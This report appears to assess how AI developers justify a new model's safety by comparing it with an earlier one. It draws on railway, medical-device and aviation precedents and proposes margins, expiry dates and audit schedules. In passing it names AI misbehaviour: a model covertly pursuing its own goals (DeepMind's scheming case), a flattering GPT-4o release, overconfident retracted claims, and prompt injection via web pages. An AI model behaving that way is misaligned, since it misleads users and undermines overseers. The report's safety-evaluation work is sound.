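For Opus 5, Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaved when directing other agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft, so a model from the same family can be a useful critic, at least of a written report.

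Anthropic's staff also read hundreds of transcripts, and AISI ran its own tests. AISI's work on the incident wasn't fully independent of Claude either, because it used Opus 5 both to run the simulated scenarios and to classify the results, including those for Opus 5 itself. Checking whether a model tried to deliver malicious code is at least easier than checking whether it was honest. For less clear-cut behavior, a developer could have people and another company's model score a sample of the same transcripts, then look closely at the cases where their scores differ from the usual judge's.

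## Similarity claims in railways, medical devices and aviation

Tests can show how far two models differ, but someone still has to decide how similar they must be before a finding about one can be applied to the other. Railways, medical devices and aviation all have legal rules that let a company base part of its safety argument for a new product on an older one. The railway rules require the most careful treatment of differences between the two products, while medical devices and aviation have each had a notorious failure.

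### Railways: analyse whatever differs

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how a company must assess a change to a railway in the EU. Unless national rules define a significant change, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether a change that affects safety is significant. If it decides the change isn't significant, it only has to document its reasons for deciding so.

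For a significant change, the company lists the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk directly, or compare the new system with a similar one, called a reference system. A reference system must meet four conditions, and an AI developer could meet some of them:

| Condition for the reference system | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | Could a developer meet it? |
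|---|---|---|
| Its use has proven it acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval | The reference model passes today's tests | Largely, by rerunning the tests |
| It has similar functions and interfaces | Similar abilities and tools | For tools, yes; for abilities, only those it tests |
| It works under similar operating conditions | Similar customers, access and instructions | At launch, but customers' uses change |
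| It works in a similar environment | Similar attackers and similar AI tools available elsewhere | Not reliably, because outsiders control these |

If the reference system meets all four criteria, the company can accept the risks from the hazards it covers. Any difference between the two systems needs its own argument. For example, an operator might want to use door controls from Spanish trains in northern Finland. It might use the Spanish trains as its reference for the risk of trapping a passenger's coat, but it would have to show separately that ice doesn't block the sensors. If it couldn't show that the Finnish doors were at least as safe, it would have to add protection against ice.

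This rule about differences provides most of the protection, and it might have exposed the danger of the Nimrod's duct. An AI developer could apply the rule to the tools, system prompt and classifiers around a model by listing each change to them, but it can't do the same for retrained weights.

The requirement that the reference system would still qualify for approval is also valuable, because it stops a company from relying on an approval granted when standards were laxer. The EU's AI code is weaker here, since it accepts some models as references because of their release date. But under the railway wording, a system proven safe in use would "therefore" still qualify, which comes close to treating a good record as a substitute for analysis.

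The company must also add up the safety-related changes that it has judged too small to matter since it last applied the full process, or since the regulation took effect if that is later. An AI developer could easily keep a log of such changes, and OpenAI's five changes to GPT-5.2 in a month would then count together. But the count restarts after each full assessment, so the safety margin could still shrink.

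Two other criteria are whether the company can monitor a change and whether it can undo it. Developers that publish their model's weights do badly on both, while those that host their own model do fairly well, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

An independent assessor checks how the company handled a significant change. The assessor can be part of the same company if the assessor meets the competence and independence requirements. The company can reject the assessor's findings, but it has to justify the rejection in writing.

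### Medical devices: no worse than the last one

In the United States, companies bring most moderate-risk medical devices to market by comparing each one with a device already legally on sale, called a predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must agree that the two are "substantially equivalent". This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. The stricter alternative, premarket approval, requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

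Reviewing a medical device by comparing it with one already on the market saves a lot of time. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) report in *Left to Their Own Devices* that the average 510(k) review, which uses this comparison, took 54 days in 2006, while premarket approval took 283. Only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

Under the legal test summarised in the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the existing device it is compared with. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company can't sell the device until the FDA agrees, whereas AI developers mostly approve their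 own comparisons.

#### How the chain drifts

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices on sale before the law of 1976. Over several steps, the newest device can end up very different from the first, which critics call "predicate creep". Hines and colleagues give a short example:

1. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tests for illicit drugs.
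2. In 2005 it cleared software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, with the drug kit as the predicate.
3. In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where a cancer began, with the autoimmune software as the predicate.

All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database. But a method that works for drugs may not work for tumours, and a mistake about cancer has quite different consequences.

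Chains can also be much larger. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot through a network of 50 devices. The FDA had filed them under 15 product codes, including codes for surgical gauze and operating tables. They suggest watching for new codes in a chain as a quick sign of drift, since comparing the technical details of every device takes far longer.

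#### The metal-on-metal hip

The best-known case is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Shoulder Arthritis, 2018) excerpts their article.

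In 2010 the hip registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the device had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

Besides the long chain, another problem was that the hip combined three features that the FDA had accepted by comparison with different devices, according to Lefkovich and Rothenberg. Nobody had tested the combination in a clinical trial before the hip was sold. After the hip had passed by comparison, the stricter premarket approval process stopped a related DePuy implant with the same kind of metal joint. In 2009 the FDA told the company that the related implant's safety data were inadequate.

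Laboratory tests also gave too little warning. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* summarises an analysis of more than 2,000 failed metal hips from several manufacturers, which had worn more than the tests submitted before clearance predicted. Failed hips have probably worn more than typical ones, so the analysis doesn't show how wrong the tests were on average. The discrepancy was still serious, and the FDA helped develop tests with more extreme loads. An AI developer that replaces human trials with automated tests runs a similar risk if those tests are less demanding than real use.

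#### What the FDA changed

Congress intended high-risk devices like these hips to go through premarket approval. But types already on sale in 1976, and new devices equivalent to them, could avoid it until the FDA issued an order for that type. The FDA issued the order for metal-on-metal hips only in February 2016. *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave manufacturers until 18 May to apply. That was more than seven years after Australia's registry first reported a high rate of repeat surgery with the ASR XL. No metal-on-metal total hip now has FDA approval for sale in the United States.

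The FDA also tightened its rules on predicates in 2014, when its guidance ruled out "split predicates", where a company takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another (FDA Law Blog, *Choice of Secondary Predicate versus Reference Devices in a 510(k) Submission*, 2022). Companies may still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use, so untested combinations remain a danger.

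Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar weakness. It used two reference models, Mythos Preview, which had restricted access, and Opus 4.7, which was less capable, so neither matched the new model in both capability and availability.

UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) points out that a recalled device can still serve as a predicate if the company withdrew it voluntarily. In 2023 the FDA proposed that companies avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, and choose ones that perform at least as well as expected. The proposal wasn't binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as "Under Construction".

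The FDA had earlier considered discouraging predicates more than ten years old. It changed its mind because an old implant may have a useful long-term record, while newer software may have better security. AI developers face the same choice when they pick a reference model, since an older model has been used more but its assessment may predate the latest attacks.

#### Which risks a comparison should settle

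Most 510(k) devices are not recalled, as the ASR XL was. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. Premarket approval is the stricter route and handles the riskier devices, so this doesn't mean that comparison with an existing device is the safer method, but it does show that clinical trials don't guarantee safety either.

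There is also no good evidence that citing many predicates is dangerous in itself. *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, an analysis by the FDA's device centre (CDRH), covers 18,332 submissions. Using five or more predicates did not appear to be an independent risk factor, though the centre warned that its data were too limited for a reliable answer.

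The most important protection is probably the rule that high-risk devices can't use the comparison route, though the FDA took decades to apply it to metal hips. An AI developer could adopt this rule by not relying on comparison alone to settle its most severe risks. Under that rule, Anthropic would have needed more direct evidence that Opus 5 was below the higher weapons threshold. The "same intended use" test would help much less, because general-purpose models are intended for almost any use, so nearly any two would pass.

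The test is more useful for AI with a single medical purpose, but even there companies can apply it loosely. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 machine-learning devices the agency authorised in 2024 came through 510(k). More than a third of the predicates did not use machine learning. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes three intensive-care products whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

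The FDA also lets companies agree with it in advance on certain updates to an algorithm, and 28 of the 168 devices had such a plan. Agreeing on updates in advance is easier for a device that detects one disease on one kind of scan, because the company can measure whether an update makes the device miss more cases.

### Aviation: keeping part of an old certificate

In *Delivering Safety Safely*, a lecture on the RAF's new Chinook helicopters, Summers (2025) asks why anyone should assess an aircraft that "doesn't look that different" from the 1961 original. Summers answers by listing changes since then, including more complex systems, modifications made only for Britain, and different safety standards.

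Airliner manufacturers face this question whenever they update an old design. Each design has a certification basis, the set of safety rules it must meet. Under the US "changed product rule", a manufacturer normally has to meet the rules in force when it applies for the change. It can keep to older rules if the change isn't significant, if the change doesn't affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

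The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft from 1967. Boeing kept much of the older cockpit design, and the FAA excused the MAX from parts of a newer rule on warnings to the crew. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

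The original MCAS acted on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The changed product rule explains only part of this. MCAS was new to the 737, so the old certificate did not justify failing to analyse it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault, but it left MCAS out of their manuals, and the crews had to deal with several warnings at once. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that the FAA evaluate every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

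Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to review its assumptions about pilots and its approach to changed aircraft. The law also set a two-year deadline after which newly certified airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022, when two more MAX versions were at risk of missing the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for extra safety features.

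Passengers are protected by the requirement that the old assumptions still hold. An AI developer could write down its own assumptions, such as that monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and test them again on each new model. It could also test the complete product, with its system prompt, tools and classifiers, far more cheaply than Boeing can test an aircraft. Assumptions about people are harder to get right. Boeing misjudged pilots even though they were professionals with standard training, which chatbot users don't have.

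### Products with a fixed job

Railway doors, hip implants and airliners have specified functions, so a company can say what a new version must do and look for differences that affect those functions. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions. Customers find new uses for it after launch, and some try to make it do things its developer never intended. A business can also connect a model to new tools in an afternoon, far faster than an airline could convert a passenger jet into a different kind of aircraft.

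Developers can partly get around this problem by listing dangers instead of functions and comparing two models on each danger. Railway companies similarly list "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, but they know what a door is supposed to do and can work through the ways it might fail. Dangers in AI models are harder to foresee. Before 2025, few people would have thought to check whether training a model on insecure code would worsen its answers on other subjects.

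## How to state a comparative safety claim with limits

A developer can't foresee every way a new model might be dangerous, but it can state exactly what its comparison with an earlier model covers and when that comparison stops applying. The claim "no more capable than the last model" specifies neither. A claim that specifies both would have six parts. Regulators or developers already use most of them in some form, but no developer seems to use all six together.

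| Part of the claim | Already in use? |
|---|---|
| A fixed reference model with a full assessment | Yes, under the EU code, though models from before July 2025 are exempt from the assessment |
| A separate margin for each danger | Partly; the EU code requires a comparison for each risk but sets no figures |
| A list of changes and the hazards each could bring | Partly; developers tell the EU how a model differs from their others |
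| A list of assumptions taken over untested | Partly; system cards mention some of them |
| An expiry date | Rarely; six-monthly reports come closest |
| Events that void the claim | Yes, under the EU code |

The closest existing precedent for a comparative safety claim is the test for "similarly safe or safer" models in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of its AI code of practice that covers severe risks. METR (2025) includes a section on such models in a sample safety framework that any developer can copy, though METR doesn't present the sample as ideal.

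### The six parts

The reference should be a dated version, plus the system prompt, tools and classifiers that the developer tested with it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Anyone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reference would inherit that ambiguity. Outsiders also need to be able to find the assessment that matches the reference. The checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes whether a model card names the exact version tested, and whether the model on sale can be matched to a published evaluation.

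Each danger needs its own margin, set before the tests. Lee and colleagues offer a template based on a non-inferiority test, but their worked example shows how easily a margin can be too generous. In it, an AI model replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. Scores were inconsistent 3.0% of the time with two people and 2.8% with one person and the AI, and the allowed difference was 5%. If that means five percentage points, inconsistency could have risen to 8% and the new process would still have counted as no worse.

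A developer could instead set the margin as a share, say a quarter, of the gap between the reference model's score and the danger line. With the line at 100, a reference model that scores 60 would get a margin of 10 points, and one that scores 96 would get a margin of one point. The developer would compare every release with the same reference model until the next full assessment. Even if each new reference model used up its whole margin, three-quarters of the previous gap would remain, so a series of small steps could not cross the line unless the tests were wrong. This rule is this report's own suggestion, and the choice of a quarter is arbitrary. As the gap shrinks, the tests must be more precise, and eventually it is easier to assess the new model directly.

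The list of changes should cover training, tools, access and safeguards, and include the new hazards each change might bring. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends linking each part of a safety case to the hazard analysis behind it, so that the developer can see which parts to revise after a change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists changes a software team might overlook, including new users, new tasks and dependency updates.

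Every comparison also relies on things the developer hasn't retested. For each of these things, the claim should give the version and date of the last test and the reason for not repeating it. A reader could then see that, for example, three successive claims about weapons all depend on one trial with human participants. Doubts about the reference model would also be less likely to disappear from later system cards.

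An expiry date ends the claim even if nobody notices a problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google assumes in its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if one model stays below an alert threshold, so will models developed before the next regular round of tests. Barrett and colleagues want developers to justify such periods, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the conclusion. A successor should get only the time left on its reference model's assessment, as with Buhl and colleagues' one-year allowance.

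Businesses that build on someone else's model have less control over when their safety claims expire. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, found that no provider's contract guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. In effect, the provider decides when an audit goes out of date and doesn't have to tell the auditor.

Finally, the claim should list the events that would end it early. The EU code already requires such a list, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results can also be grounds for an update under the code. The wording matters because optional language leaves the developer free to do nothing. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' safety frameworks, records one instance where a safety case that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

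Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes tying each piece of evidence to a particular configuration, with an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that one event needn't invalidate all the evidence. A developer that replaced a classifier would lose its evidence on jailbreaks but keep its test results on what the model could do without safeguards. This seems sensible, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests much the same for robots. But Srivastava has not tested whether the scheme improves decisions, and it works only if the developer has listed the dependencies correctly. A developer that retrains a model may have to treat nearly all the evidence about the model's behavior as out of date, because it doesn't know which behaviors have changed.

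### Dynamic safety cases

A developer could automate part of this. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, in which live measurements support the claims in the argument. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as a partly automated system for revising a safety case as the AI system changes. It could work like this:

1. The developer writes a claim that it can measure, such as "the classifiers stop at least 99% of our test attacks".
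2. It chooses an indicator, here the weekly share of attacks stopped, and fixes the acceptable range in advance.
3. Software attaches each new result to the claim, with the date and the model version.
4. If a result falls outside the range, the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depends on it. Staff then have to fix the safeguard or revise the argument.

In an ordinary safety case, a monitoring team might record the same bad result in a spreadsheet while the published argument stayed unchanged. Linking the argument to the monitoring results makes it much harder to keep citing a conclusion after its evidence has failed. Lee and colleagues extend the idea to updates, proposing that the developer compare each new version with the last, keep the indicators within their ranges, and record who approved the change.

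Checking more indicators produces more false alarms. A developer that checked 50 indicators every week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, would get about 26 false alarms a year. Staff might respond by ignoring alarms or widening the acceptable ranges.

The tools aren't ready either. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) still lists a gap in showing automatically which claims a software change affects and which evidence remains usable. Without that ability, faster programming only shifts the delay to safety reviewers. There are also no agreed criteria yet that are detailed enough for auditing frontier models, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

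The most serious limit is that an indicator shows only what it measures. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and an indicator based on the attacks Anthropic already knew about might have looked fine throughout. Counting disasters gives no advance warning, so developers have to choose earlier signs, such as successful test attacks, and they may choose the wrong ones. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision, and a set of favorable indicators could be used in the same way.

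### A worked example

Suppose a developer fully assessed version R on 15 January and wants to release version N on 1 June. The developer sets margins using the quarter rule. A higher score means more danger on every test below, and the second-to-last column gives N's score minus R's with a 95% confidence interval.

| Danger | Danger line | R's score | Room left | Margin | Difference | Within margin? |
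|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 70 | 50 | 20 | 5 | +1 (−2 to +4) | Yes |
| Automated research | 60 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | +3 (0 to +6) | Yes |
| Harmful answers | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.25 points | −0.04 (−0.21 to +0.13) | Yes |
| Hacking | 80 | 72 | 8 | 2 | +1 (−2 to +4) | No |

N passes only if the upper end of the interval is within the margin. The test of harmful answers needed about 25,000 prompts per version because its margin is small.

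The developer then lists what has changed:

- **Training:** N had two more months of training on code. This could make it better at hacking or weaken its refusals, and the tests in the table cover both.
- **Tools:** N can browse the web, so attackers could hide instructions in web pages. R had no browser, so there is nothing to compare, and the developer tests N directly for this.
- **Safeguards:** The classifiers are the same, but they might miss harmful answers that N words differently. The developer measured the rate of harmful answers with the classifiers running.
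- **Access:** The customers are the same.

The developer also carries over three assumptions without testing them. A January trial found that R gave people without expertise little help with biology, and the developer assumes the same is true of N. It assumes that its testers got as much out of N as out of R. It also assumes that nobody outside the company has a much better jailbreak than the ones it used.

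The January assessment allowed for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, so the claim about N expires on the following 15 January, after seven and a half months. It expires sooner if a new attack pushes harmful answers above 1.25% on either version, if someone finds a serious fault in the January trial, or if the developer adds a tool or opens N to new groups of customers.

With these limits, the developer could publish something like this:

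> Version N is within our stated margins of version R on biological weapons, automated research and harmful answers. We apply R's conclusions on these dangers to N until 15 January, unless one of the listed events happens first. We make no such claim about hacking.

The measured gain and its uncertainty are the same in hacking as in biology. The comparison works in biology because R was 20 points below the line. In hacking, R was only eight points below it, so the comparison isn't precise enough to show that N is safe, though it may well be. If the measured gain stayed at one point, the developer would need an interval a third as wide to show this, which takes about nine times as many test tasks.

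A fresh test would be a better use of that effort. The developer could give skilled testers a version of N without safeguards and find out whether it can do what the danger line describes. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks, so this might delay the release by a month. Alternatively, the developer could treat N as already over the line and release it with the stronger safeguards this calls for, provided it has tested them on N.

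### Who judges that a model is "no more capable"

At present the developer usually decides. It has the test results, knows how it trained both models and can reach a decision within days. It also wants to release the model. Barrett and colleagues point out that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system.

DeepMind assumed in its argument that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it. The outside reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This is a good objection, and people inside a company might miss it if they all shared the assumption.

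But one round of review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Anthropic's releases in 2026 were sometimes six weeks apart. Reviewers with better access might work faster, since Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct some material that DeepMind hadn't published. Even so, outsiders probably can't review every release this thoroughly.

It is also difficult for auditors to be independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria, and to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other industries, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees coming from one client. Staying below that may be hard with so few frontier developers to audit.

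A rule fixed in advance takes little effort to apply and makes it harder for the developer to explain away an awkward result. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Doing so would have settled the doubt about Anthropic's choice of RNA measure for Opus 4.8. But a fixed rule can still be a bad one, and developers may learn to train models that do well on the chosen measures.

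Developers can also change the rule. *Silent Revision* classes one change at OpenAI as a silent weakening. OpenAI added its lenient rule for distilled and fine-tuned models in a footnote but left it out of the framework's list of twelve changes.

It is probably best to divide the work between the developer and outside reviewers. The developer would publish its margins and measures before testing and apply them to each release. The reviewers would examine those margins and measures once or twice a year and recalculate some of the comparisons from the raw results. This combination is this report's own suggestion, although each part has precedents. The EU code does nearly the reverse by waiving outside evaluation for "similarly safe" models.

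### The cost of testing every release

Some people object that requiring more tests would waste scarce effort. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that "there has to be some threshold", because nobody wants a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to need a full round of tests. He was still glad Anthropic had run a shortened set. A practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change.

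The objection is strongest when an update makes a model safer. If a chatbot is encouraging people's delusions, its developer shouldn't leave it running for a month while experts test whether the corrected version can design a virus. Often the developer can go back to the last assessed version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Going back needs no new comparison if the surrounding system is also the same. Otherwise, the developer can release the fix after a few targeted tests and do the rest later.

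Developers can save effort on other releases in at least three ways. To compare them, suppose a developer makes nine releases a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in mid-2026. Each release gets two days of automated tests, and a full assessment takes another 20 working days.

| Schedule | Full assessments a year | Days of testing a year | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every release | 9 | 198 | Not by the developers discussed here |
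| Tiered testing, if a third of releases count as major | 3 | 78 | Yes, in various forms |
| Full assessment every six months | 2 | 58 | Partly, through Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Full assessment of one release in three, drawn at random | 3 on average | 78 | No, suggested here |

Tiered testing puts the most effort where the developer expects the most danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends it for robots, with targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for major ones. Tiered testing shares a weakness with OpenAI's optional deep dives. If the lighter tests miss a danger, the developer may classify every affected release as minor.

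A fixed schedule avoids this because the full assessment happens even if the less intensive tests find nothing. But a model released just after one assessment may wait months for the next, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Reviewing priorities continuously would be quicker, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that this requires more resources and better monitoring. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring in between.

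If releases are chosen at random for full assessment, the developer can't time a release to avoid one, and staff have a reason to prepare each comparison as if someone will check it. But with a one-in-three chance of selection each time, there is about a 13% chance that five releases in a row go without a full assessment. If the lighter tests missed the same danger in every release, it would go undetected throughout. Full assessments every six months leave no such gap, so random selection is a poor substitute for them.

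Fully assessing a random selection of releases can, however, measure how often the more limited tests are wrong. The EU code requires developers to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when setting safety margins, but a developer can't know that accuracy if it never fully assesses the models it has cleared by comparison. Learning it this way would be slow. If three randomly chosen releases all turned out as expected, the error rate could still be as high as 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three, and after nine it could still be as high as 28%. Developers could learn faster by pooling results if their tests were similar enough.

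The three schedules can be combined. A developer could use tiers for everyday decisions, run a full assessment at least every six months, and also fully assess a random sample of the releases it had classed as minor. Models close to a danger threshold should be more likely to be selected, because a wrong comparison matters most for them. Someone outside the company should make the selection, and only after the developer has committed to a result from the less extensive tests.
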